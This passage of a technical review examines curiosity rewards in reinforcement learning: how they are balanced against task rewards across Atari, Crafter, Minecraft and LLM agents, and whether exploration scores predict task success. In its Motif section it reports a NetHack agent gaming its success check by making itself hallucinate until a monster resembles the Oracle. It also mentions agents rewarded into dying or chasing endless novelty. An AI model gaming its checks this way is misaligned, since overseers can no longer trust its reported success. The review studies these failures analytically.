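Without the world model's curiosity reward, the agent struggled even to learn to give valid commands. With the full reward, its average diversity score, which measures how much the screens it visited differed, rose from about 0.2 to just over 0.5. GPT-4o, a much larger model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 0.25 at best.

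The diversity score is very close to what the agent was trained to maximise, so its rise shows that the training worked but not that the agent became better at using a computer. An agent that kept opening unrelated windows would score well. Niu and colleagues also report that agents got stuck on content that is always new, such as the first item on a news page or a video site. During training, the world model's error fell slightly and then stayed high. They interpret this as lasting curiosity, but the error would also stay high if the agent were watching a television that showed random noise.

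*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that language-model agents should investigate their surroundings. It finds four ingredients in earlier work on curiosity: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for improvement in the model, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. ScreenExplorer has a world model that learns as the agent explores, and its reward shapes the agent's actions. But it rewards the size of the prediction error rather than improvement, which leaves it open to the noisy-TV problem.

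*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses curiosity more narrowly. It rewards agents for reaching screens unlike any they have seen, and uses the highest-scoring runs to find interesting snippets of play. An agent can spend its time on a pointless novelty without spoiling a task, because its runs serve only to provide material for later use.

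## Balancing curiosity against the task reward

An agent trained on curiosity alone has no task to neglect. Most designers who add a curiosity reward do have a task in mind, and they usually train the agent on a weighted sum,

r = r_task + λ r_curiosity.

Here λ sets how much a unit of curiosity reward is worth in units of task reward. (It has nothing to do with the λ in classifier-free guidance.) Training then looks for the policy π with the highest

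J_mixed(π) = J_task(π) + λ J_curiosity(π),

where each J is an expected discounted total. Researchers call this the *mixed objective*. The evaluator, however, counts only J_task, and a policy can raise the sum by giving up some task reward for a larger amount of curiosity reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by giving every policy the same extra total. A curiosity reward can't do that, because its whole purpose is to pay some policies more than others.

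### Two corridors

Suppose an agent at a fork has time to explore one of two corridors per episode. The short corridor has 4 new cells and ends at a task reward of 5. The long one has 20 new cells and no task reward. If each new cell gives a curiosity reward of 1, weighted by λ, and we ignore discounting, the total reward is 5 + 4λ for the short corridor and 20λ for the long one. The long corridor therefore gives more reward when λ is above 0.3125.

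At λ = 0.3, the short corridor scores 6.2 against 6.0 for the alternative, and the agent collects the full task reward. At λ = 0.35, the corridor scores 6.4 against 7.0, and the agent collects no task reward. A designer can't work out the threshold without already knowing the map, and it also depends on how the game keeps score. Chen and colleagues looked for the λ that would make the two rewards about equal in size, and arrived at 5 for the Atari game *Venture*, 23 for *James Bond* and 388 for *Enduro*.

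Many curiosity rewards fade as places become familiar, which can bring the agent back to the task. If λ = 1 and each cell gives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit, the long corridor yields 20 on the first trip, 14.1 on the second, 11.5 on the third and 10 on the fourth. A fifth trip would yield 8.9, but the unvisited short corridor yields 9 (5 from the task and 4 from curiosity), so the agent goes there instead. It will still return to the long corridor now and then, because the bonus in the short corridor fades too. But it never makes more than 15 trips down the long corridor, because the sixteenth would yield exactly 5 and the short corridor always yields more than that.

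This solution works only if the agent runs out of new places. If every trip offers a fresh corridor of 20 cells, as is nearly always possible in Minecraft, the agent earns a bonus of 20 each time and never turns back. Chen and colleagues built a small grid world where the bonus persisted for a different reason. The goal was at the top of the map, and in every episode red dots appeared at new random positions along a corridor at the bottom. The dots kept attracting an agent that received the task reward plus a random network distillation (RND) bonus, and it earned less task reward than an agent with no curiosity bonus.

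A designer can also lower λ on a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this option and warns that a persistent curiosity reward may bias the trained policy away from the best solution. A schedule works even if the corridors never run out, since λ eventually drops below 0.3125. But the schedule doesn't depend on what the agent has found, so λ may drop before the agent has seen the task reward.

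### Sixty Atari games

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) measured how often a curiosity reward helps. They added four curiosity rewards, one at a time, to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow: two kinds of pseudo-count, prediction error in inverse-model features, and RND. The baseline had no curiosity reward and explored by taking random actions, about 1% of the time after an initial period.

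In *Montezuma's Revenge*, both pseudo-counts and RND scored about 5,000 points, far above the baseline. In the six other games classed as hard to explore, the curious agents did no better than the baseline, and in *Gravitar* they did worse. Across all 60 games, the curiosity rewards raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly the same amount in others. The table shows some of the extremes after 50 million frames of training.

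| Game | Occasional random actions | Pseudo-count (CTS) | Inverse-model features | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 5,840 | 2,088 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 61 | 62 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues found no sign that the losses were confined to easy games, where the agent had no need to explore. They also suspected the tuning, since researchers usually choose λ by how well the agent does in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Retuning two of the methods on five other games helped on those five but not on easy games outside the set. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help in the hard games either, except for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They suggest that Rainbow already replays rare, important moments many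 times during training, so it may benefit less from a bonus for revisiting them.

The only method that improved scores across the whole set adds adjustable noise to the network's weights and does not change the reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the method's consistency to optimising the true reward rather than a proxy.

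Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 61 games with a different learning algorithm, PPO. A randomly chosen run with RND had a 0.49 probability of beating a randomly chosen run without it on the same game, counting ties as half, which is about even odds. RND helped most in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it raised the average score from 0.2 to 2,280, and hurt most in *James Bond*, where the average fell from 13,416 to 3,972.

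The effect of a curiosity reward seems to depend on the learning algorithm and the choice of λ as much as on the game. Curiosity does not always lower the score in *James Bond*, where RND scored 633 and the baseline 601 in Ali Taïga and colleagues' runs. In *Chopper Command*, RND cut the score by two-thirds with Rainbow but raised it slightly with PPO.

A curiosity bonus is more likely to help when an agent is stuck. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested several agents on a task where they had to cross a path and were penalized for each fall. Without a bonus, some learned to avoid falling by staying in the safe area until time ran out, so they never reached the reward at the far end. One curiosity bonus got these agents learning in every run, and another in most runs. They fell more often but reached the goal. The bonus made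 almost no difference to agents that were already succeeding.

### Task reward as a constraint

Chen and colleagues' own method, *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO), tries to give the agent curiosity only where curiosity costs nothing. It maximises the mixed objective subject to a condition:

J_task(π) = the highest J_task that any policy can reach.

In the corridor example, this rules out the long corridor for any λ, because that route earns 0 and the best possible reward is 5. If both corridors paid 5, the agent could take the one with more to see.

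Since nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance, EIPO trains two policies side by side. The *task policy* learns from the task reward alone, and its current performance stands in for the unknown maximum. The *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + α) r_task + r_curiosity,

where α is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. Training repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from what happens. This lets the task policy profit from anything that curiosity turned up.
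2. When that stops helping, the task policy plays and the mixed policy learns.
3. When that stops helping too, the algorithm compares how much task reward each policy earns and updates α ← α − β [J_task(mixed) − J_task(task)], where β is a small step size.

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, giving the task reward more weight. In the corridor, the mixed policy switches to the short route once 5(1 + α) + 4 exceeds 20, or α > 2.2. Multiplying the task reward by 3.2 is the same as setting λ to 1/3.2 = 0.3125, the threshold from before, but this time no one needs to know the map to find it. If neither policy has found the task reward yet, both earn zero, so α doesn't change and the mixed policy keeps exploring.

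In the grid world with the red dots, α fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million. EIPO earned more there than either the RND agent or the task-only agent. Across the 61 Atari games, a run of EIPO beat a run of task-only training with probability 0.65. Against RND with a λ that shrank on a fixed schedule, the figure was 0.59. Here are average scores for some of the games:

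| Game | Task reward only | Task reward plus RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,146 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 48,303 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| *Asterix* | 14,313 | 14,113 | 12,472 |

In the first four rows, EIPO roughly matches or beats the better of the other two. In *Gopher* it loses the whole benefit of curiosity, and in *Asterix* it does worse than both.

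EIPO also rescales the task reward according to how much it varies, so that a given weight has roughly the same effect in every game, and some of the improvement comes from this simpler change. When Chen and colleagues added only the rescaling to RND, RND scored 13,474 in *James Bond*, so rescaling alone undid the damage there. It scored only 12,121 in *Elevator Action*, where the constraint does appear to matter.

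Averages can also make these methods look better than they are. In the 30 games where RND beat task-only training, EIPO scored on average 436 times as much as the task-only agent, but about 95% of that average comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task-only agent averaged a fifth of a point. EIPO's median was 1.13 times the task-only score, slightly below plain RND's 1.22.

EIPO takes several shortcuts. Each policy learns from the other's play, which gives reliable estimates only if the two behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far their action probabilities can drift apart in one update. The derivation also assumes that the two are identical at the start of step 2. This assumption looks weakest when the policies turn opposite ways at a fork, which is the case the method is meant for. The policies also share the layers that process the image, so training one can damage the other,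 and Chen and colleagues had to add training terms to prevent this.

The gains were less consistent when prediction error in inverse-model features replaced RND as the curiosity reward. In *Kaboom!* the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so this reward encourages the agent to die. EIPO narrowed the resulting gap. In *Enduro* it couldn't fully remove the curiosity reward's effect, and scores stayed low.

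Changing a bonus's weight cannot make it useful if it rewards the wrong behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example with four possible observations, in which an agent can either inspect something informative or keep a varying display running. Inspection leads to few distinct observations, so over a long enough period a 1/√n bonus favours the display, another case of the noisy-TV problem.

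### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

An agent can learn with many values of λ at once instead of searching for one good value. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained one network to produce 32 policies. The network receives λ as an input, with values from 0 to 0.3. The λ = 0 policy is trained to maximise the task reward alone, and the team ran only that policy at test time.

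They needed a way to turn off the curiosity reward because it never fades permanently. It compares each view with a memory of the current episode, and that memory starts empty every episode. In the corridor example, the long route would keep earning a reward of 20 on every trip. This keeps the exploring policies returning to familiar places that might lead somewhere, and the task policy benefits because all 32 policies share what the network has learned.

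In *Pong*, Never Give Up scored much higher with the curiosity bonus turned off. A version with a single policy at λ = 0.3 scored −9.4, while the λ = 0 policy from the family of 32 scored 19.6. People scored 14.6. In *Pitfall!*, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points and crossed 14 rooms before reaching its first reward. No earlier method had scored above zero in that game without human demonstrations or hand-built features. Overall, Never Give Up beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 games.

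But the sharing has a drawback. In *Breakout* the agent scored 533, while the algorithm it builds on scored 838 without any curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that what the network learns for curiosity still interferes slightly with the task policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the most exploratory policy outscored the λ = 0 policy, apparently because reaching the second level takes a long series of moves that aren't rewarded until much later.

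Never Give Up also gives all 32 policies equal playing time, including those that contribute nothing. Its successor, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), learns which ones to use. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses a policy based on past game scores, excluding the curiosity reward. It uses only the most recent 160 episodes because the policies keep changing as they train. Agent57 also estimates future task reward and future curiosity reward with separate networks, which makes training more stable when the two rewards differ greatly in size. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games.

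In the corridor, Agent57 would earn a task reward of 5 from settings with λ below 0.3125 and 0 from the rest, so it would soon settle on the ones that earn 5. Like EIPO, though, it needs a task reward that a program can compute, and many open-world tasks don't have one.

### Going back before exploring further

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trace much of the trouble to memory rather than to the choice of λ. They describe two problems. In *detachment*, an agent loses track of a place it had reached. Suppose it explores half of one corridor, then all of another. The explored half of the first corridor no longer gives a bonus, so nothing draws the agent back to the unexplored half. In *derailment*, the agent tries to return to a distant place but keeps exploring on the way. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it will complete a 300-step route without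 a random action in only about 1 of every 20 attempts.

Go-Explore stores promising states, returns to one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. It then trains a policy on the best routes it found, much as other researchers train on human demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that in the first tests the method averaged 43,763 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the best curiosity methods averaged around 11,500. With some easily supplied knowledge of the game, it averaged 666,474.

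Returning to a saved state is easy in a game emulator, which can reload it exactly. A Minecraft agent that can't reload has to walk back, so it must navigate well as well as remember where it has been. The agent also has to judge which states are promising, and the corridor example shows that a poor measure of promise can badly mislead it.

### When ignoring the goal is the better way to reach it

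So far, attention to the task has been the remedy for too much curiosity, but it can also keep an agent from succeeding. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot using six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT kept the better networks in each generation and varied them to produce new ones.

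In one condition, "better" meant finishing closer to the goal. In the other, which they called *novelty search*, it meant finishing somewhere new. They scored a robot's end position x by its average distance from the k nearest end positions of other robots,

ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)],

where the μs come from the current population and an archive of earlier novel positions. The novelty score made no use of the goal. The program checked for it only to know when to stop.

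The mazes had dead ends near the goal. A robot rewarded for closeness would settle in one of them, because getting out means first moving away from the goal. The table shows how many runs, each of up to 250,000 trials, produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Rewarded for closeness | Rewarded for novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
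| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed only a third as many trials. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing robots at random. (A later passage of the paper puts the figure at four successes instead of three, which makes no difference.)

The last row matters most for open worlds. With two outer walls removed, a robot could leave the maze and finish at any number of new spots outside without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then failed 95% of the time. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search needs an environment that limits the possible behaviours. Minecraft is much more like the maze with missing walls than the enclosed one.

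They also tried novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Rewarding distance directly worked worse than novelty search, even though distance was the intended task. Robots rewarded for distance averaged 2.88 metres, and in more than 40% of runs the best robot took fewer than four steps. Novelty search, which rewarded any unfamiliar pattern of movement, even a new way of falling over, averaged 4.04 metres. Walking depends on swinging the legs, but early attempts usually end in a fall, so a distance reward discards them.

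Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one, and Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the solution with an ordinary objective. The designer also has to choose what counts as different. End position was a natural choice in a maze where the task was to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley instead compared robots only by their distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

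Novelty guided the search for robots that could solve the mazes, but the successful robots typically went straight through. Go-Explore and Never Give Up also separate exploration from the final behavior, since both explore in order to train a policy that then pursues the task. An agent trained on the mixed objective uses a single policy for exploration and the task, so it can keep exploring out of curiosity during the test.

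### Two rewards that misfire together

All these methods assume that the task reward is the reliable part of the sum. *Motif* (2023) describes a case in the dungeon game NetHack where it wasn't. *Motif* had a language model judge what looked like progress in the game, and turned those judgements into a reward. An agent trained on this reward alone played rather like a careful person, and it survived longer and killed more monsters than other agents.

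The team then added the reward for an existing task, reaching a character called the Oracle. The program that checks for success looks for the Oracle's symbol next to the player. In NetHack, a player who eats or drinks the wrong thing hallucinates and sees monsters as other creatures. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that the agent learned to make itself hallucinate until something beside it looked like the Oracle, which the program counted as success.

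Earlier algorithms trained on the same task had not found this trick, and an agent trained on the language model's reward alone played sensibly. *Motif* calls the result of combining the two rewards *misalignment by composition*. The task reward made hallucinating worthwhile, but NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster, so a hallucinating agent may have to stay alive for a long time before one takes on the right appearance. The agent learned to survive from the language model's reward.

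Better balancing would not have helped, because a hallucinating agent earns the full task reward. It would therefore satisfy EIPO's constraint, and Agent57's bandit would record a high return for the arm that produced this behavior.

### Craftax

Most of the evidence on balancing curiosity against the task reward comes from Atari, where the score is always available and the world is small. *Craftax* (2024) is closer to an open world. It combines elements of Crafter and NetHack, and the agent has to plan far ahead while new parts of the world keep opening up. The benchmark comes with tuned settings for three curiosity rewards, including RND.

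*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) used those settings to compare RND with ordinary PPO and with a new method, RePPO, which adds no exploration reward of any kind. Each agent trained for a billion steps, in five runs. Some versions of PPO and RND also received an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping actions varied. RePPO did about as well as the versions with bonuses and better than PPO without one. RND did worse without the entropy bonus, so its curiosity reward didn't make up for the loss of simple randomness. The comparison doesn't include EIPO, Agent57 or Go-Explore, so it remains unclear whether a better balance would have made curiosity more useful in Craftax.

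Published values of λ give designers little guidance on what to choose for such a world. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* collected these values and found them hard to compare, because research teams scale their curiosity rewards differently before applying the weight. One method used a value of 100 in NetHack without rescaling the bonus first.

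## Whether exploration scores predict success at tasks

Designers who reward or measure exploration usually expect an agent that explores well to succeed at tasks too. To test this, researchers have to measure exploration and success separately in the same agents, so that an agent could score high on one and low on the other. The studies that come closest differ a good deal in how they define exploration and success.

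### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They watched a video about the controls, but nobody told them the game's goal or showed them a score. The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. One earned a reward for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. The other two earned only curiosity rewards, NovelD for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory and APT for reaching varied situations.

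The team scored exploration in five ways. Map coverage counts only the ground a player walked over. The other four scores depend on achievements. Two measure the share of achievements unlocked, one per episode and one over all episodes. The other two measure how broadly and how deeply the player got into the tree of achievements, where making a pickaxe, for example, first requires wood.

Adults beat both curiosity-trained agents on all five scores. The agent trained on achievements matched the adults on achievements per episode, which is close to what its reward measured. But the agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. The two tree-based scores, breadth and depth, were correlated in children (0.51) but not in adults, since some adults built on what they already had while others looked for different things to do.

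### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

Lidayan and colleagues then tested whether three quantities from information theory that designers use as the basis for curiosity rewards rise with achievement. They described a player's *state* by the contents of the square in front of the player, the inventory, and any increase in food, health or another status, but not by position. A player who crosses a field of grass with the same inventory stays in the same state, so running away would add almost nothing to any measure that counts states.

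*Entropy* measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different states. If p(s) is the share of time in state s, then

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s).

A player who divides their time equally among four states has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39. A player who spends 97% of their time in one state and 1% in each of the other three has an entropy of 0.17.

*Information gain* measures how much a player learns about the game. The team approximated it by how new each action was. The nth time a player tries an action in a given state, it adds

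log(1 + n) − log n,

which is 0.69 for the first try, 0.41 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth. They divided each episode's total by the number of actions in it.

*Empowerment* measures how much the player's choice of action determines what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is log 4 = 1.39. It is zero if all four have the same result, or if the result is random and unrelated to the action, so a screen of static adds nothing to a player's empowerment. The team estimated empowerment from the results each player had experienced, then summed it over all states.

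Among people, entropy and empowerment rose with achievement scores, but information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can get high information gain by trying many actions in every state, even though most of those actions do nothing. For example, a player with an empty inventory who presses five different buttons, each requiring materials the player doesn't have, averages 0.69 in information gain per press because every press is a first try. A player who repeats one useful action five times in the same state averages only 0.36.

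There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the inventory is part of the state, so a player who makes their first pickaxe unlocks an achievement and enters a new state at once. Entropy and achievement partly count the same events. Second, playing time may matter. The team added up entropy and empowerment over everything a player did, whereas information gain is an average that falls as the easy discoveries run out. A child who quit after one lively episode would tend to have few achievements, low entropy and low empowerment, but high information gain.

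The link was also weaker among agents. The agent trained on achievements did better than NovelD on most of the exploration scores, although the two had similar entropy and empowerment. APT's reward is an estimate of entropy, but APT had less entropy than both, presumably because its reward measures variety in a more abstract description of the game. An entropy score depends heavily on what the designer counts as a state.

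In every group, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest using entropy as a guide early on and empowerment later. They also recorded what players said to themselves. Children who stated goals more often, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8), while the share of remarks that were questions was unrelated to achievements. This evidence is weak because only ten children talked enough to be included.

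### Exploring a building before the task arrives

The Crafter study compared exploration and achievement in the same stretch of play. An older study, *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman, 2020), tested prediction more directly by giving simulated robots tasks only after they had explored. The robots moved through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. One set of scans covered small, cluttered homes and offices, and the other covered large buildings averaging about 500 square metres of floor. Each robot first explored without a task while the team recorded how much area and how many objects and landmarks it reached. In the same building, it then had to walk to a given point, work out where a photograph was taken, and predict what it would see from a given spot.

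One team trained robots on four different rewards. A reward for the area seen worked best in small buildings, and one based on visit counts worked best in large buildings. A reward for prediction error was the worst in both. The robots ranked in broadly the same order on area, objects and landmarks as they did on the later tasks of placing photographs and predicting views, so in these cases the exploration scores did predict success at tasks.

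In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' tests, exploration scores predicted success less well when robots had to walk to a given point. The robots' results differed less, and one that had only learned to imitate ready-made tours did about as well as the rest. A robot that hasn't explored will assume that unknown space is empty, plan a direct route, run into a wall and have to walk back. Exploration helps only if it has revealed that wall, and a robot can see a great deal of floor without finding the few walls that matter for a particular route. The researchers had chosen routes on which this problem was likely, so the test should have favoured good explorers.

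Area was also a poor guide to which robot would do better at a task when the robots covered similar amounts. In the large buildings, the robot trained on visit counts covered 62% as much area as the best robot with access to the floor plan. A robot following a hand-written rule to always head for the edge of the known map covered 58%. The rule-following robot did better at placing photographs and predicting views, but the robot trained on visit counts found more objects.

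The team also improved the area reward. The original version can cause detachment because it gives a robot nothing for going back through rooms it has already seen. A smoother version gives a small reward that shrinks each time the robot sees the same area again. In the small buildings, it raised the landmark score from 0.57 to 0.60. Scores on the later tasks hardly changed: placing photographs went from 0.43 to 0.41, walking to a point from 0.62 to 0.63, and predicting views from 0.67 to 0.69. These changes are about as large as the variation between training runs.

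All of these experiments took place indoors, where robots that kept moving forward, including one that turned left when it hit something, did much worse than the robot that imitated tours. On an open plain, the same behaviour would have scored very well on distance.

### Language models that stop looking too soon

Agents built on language models usually explore too little, the opposite fault to running away. *Look Before You Leap* tested free exploration in three text environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. Each predefined place, object or state counted as a checkpoint. After exploring, each model summarised what it had learned. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with and without the summary, so any change in its success rate reflected how useful the exploration was. The table gives averages over the three environments.

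| Model that explored | Checkpoints found | Change in later success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Across all seven rows, the correlation between checkpoints found and later improvement is 0.94, but most of it comes from the top two. Among the other five it is −0.63, which may mean nothing with so few models. An evaluator can therefore infer very little from a coverage score of 30% rather than 20%, though a score of 90% is a good sign. A little exploration can even be harmful. In the household, notes from ten steps of exploration lowered the small model's success rate whichever of two explorers had collected them, probably because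 incomplete notes are misleading.

A stronger model probably also writes better notes, so the table can't separate how well a model explores from how well it explains what it found. A fairer test would have one model summarise every explorer's recording.

Coverage and success also moved in opposite directions for the two Qwen models. Training Qwen2.5-7B on tasks cut its coverage from 22.2% to 12.6%, but raised its own success rate without notes from 24.9% to 68.4%. An agent that has practised in a similar household can go straight to the fridge, so it needs to look around less. When the team moved objects, added distractors and changed what certain actions required, the task-trained model's success fell substantially. A model trained on both tasks and exploration did better, and exploring before starting a task reduced its losses further.

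Rewarding coverage alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate to 39.0%, well short of what task training achieved. Combining the two kinds of training, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt, raised it to 70.9%, or 73.1% if the model explored first. Exploration training seems to help mostly when an attempt goes wrong. In failed attempts, the model trained only on tasks repeated the same action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. With exploration training, it repeated the same action 24.9% of the time and recovered in 20.1% of cases.

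Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, describe an agent that explored too little. In the same science environment, it had to turn on a red light bulb that wasn't in the room where it started. Instead of searching other rooms, it kept trying to focus on the missing bulb, and its score stopped improving however long it trained. They gave the agent written tips from its earlier attempts and a bonus of 1/n for unfamiliar states, and changed how it learned from both. Its results rose by 128.6% in the science environment, compared with 11.3% in an online shop. This fits the idea that exploration helps most when the agent has to find something, but the changes were made together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the novelty bonus alone.

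### Finishing tasks without learning the world

If exploration helps agents succeed, we might expect successful agents to know their surroundings well. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* tests this in 30 text games with up to 20 rooms each. Its 224 tasks together lead through every reachable room and involve every object the player can use. After attempting them, the agent takes a quiz about the rooms, with questions such as where the apple is, which key fits a lock, or whether a box is locked.

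| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on the quiz, and the one that completed the fewest scored highest. GLM-4.6's task success fell sharply from 100% in the easiest games to much lower rates in the harder ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady.

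How the quiz is marked may explain part of this reversal. If an agent never had a chance to see the answer, for example because it never entered the room, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. This is fair to the agent, but it makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of exploration. Suppose one agent's play reveals the answers to 80 of 100 questions. It gets 45 of them right and correctly declines 15 of the other 20, for a score of 60%. A second agent's play reveals only 30 answers. It gets 10 right and correctly declines 60 of the other 70, for a score of 70%. The second agent scores higher even though it learned far less about the building.

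All four models did worst or nearly worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, scoring 28% to 44%, compared with 63% to 68% on where things were. A player can see an apple on entering the kitchen but has to try the box to find out if it is locked. The paper concludes that too little exploration holds agents back more than poor memory does. That is plausible, but an agent that never tried the box could still have scored by saying it didn't know, so some of the low scores on properties must come from guessing.

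### Settling on a partner

The amount of exploration alone can't predict success, as a simple calculation for the two-partner task in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* shows. In the main version of the task, one partner answers 60% of questions correctly and the other 50%, and the agent has 50 questions to hand out. An agent that asks each partner one question and stays with the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie, will end up with the worse partner 45% of the time. If it asked each partner ten questions first, it would still pick the worse one about a third of the time.

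An agent that always used the better partner could expect 30 correct answers. One that picked a partner at random and never switched could expect 27.5. One that alternated between the two until the end would explore as much as possible, but could also expect only 27.5. To do better, an agent has to use what it learns.

The paper compares the language models with a standard rule called *UCB*, which picks the partner with the highest value of

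(success rate so far) + √(log t / n),

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the agent has asked that partner. The second term is large for a partner the agent has rarely tried, so the rule tests both before it settles. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not do this reliably, though their instructions reminded them that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B could use two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. By the end of half its runs, it was mostly using the worse one. Including the UCB formula in its instructions cut this to 23.3% of runs. Giving it the calculated values cut it to zero, so the model could act sensibly on the value of exploring when it didn't have to calculate that value itself.

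The paper also tested a team of ten agents that each held a different piece of background text. The agents holding the useful pieces changed from one question to the next, so no partner stayed the best for long. In this team, agents that chose partners by their own judgement did worse than agents that chose at random. In a mixed team, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Consulting many different partners was a sign of success when the useful one kept changing, but a learned rule based on UCB still beat random choice, which consults partners just as widely.

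### Hidden steps in Minecraft

Ju and colleagues built their Minecraft tasks, which have hidden steps, from 3,382 simple tasks. They removed those that depend on knowledge specific to the game, such as crafting recipes, and combined the rest into 813 tasks of one to four steps. People checked all 813. An agent has three minutes of game time, and a program checks for milestones, such as whether the agent holds a particular item. The table lists some of the models and the share of tasks each completed.

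| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, and a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents has completed the whole game, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now, but the pattern of failure is still informative. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 55% of the milestones in tasks with several steps, compared with 77.7% in one-step tasks. If it had an independent 55% chance at each step, it would finish 30% of two-step tasks, 17% of three-step tasks and 9% of four-step tasks, which is close to its actual results. So each step became harder when the agent had to work out the steps itself, and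 its chance of finishing fell with each added step.

Milestones are a better proxy for success than distance because each one is part of the task, but they can still rank agents wrongly. On multi-step tasks, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4% against 40.9%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 9.8%).

Extra time to explore seldom helped. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it took an average of 73 steps (about seven seconds) out of the 1,800 allowed. Attempts that hadn't succeeded early usually never did. When Ju and colleagues sorted the model's failures by cause, trouble finding the way was the most common, while mistaking the goal accounted for only about a tenth. Memory raised the share of all tasks the model completed from 23.0%, when it could see only the latest picture, to 41.1%, when it could see up to the 20 most recent.

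In one failed attempt, the agent had to mine coal and trade it to a villager for an iron helmet. It began mining the coal ore after about two seconds but failed to collect it, then left the area and lost its direction. Any measure of displacement would have risen as it walked away from the ore. Someone who watched only the end of the recording might also conclude that the agent had ignored its instruction, although it had started with the right action.

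### When an exploration score is informative

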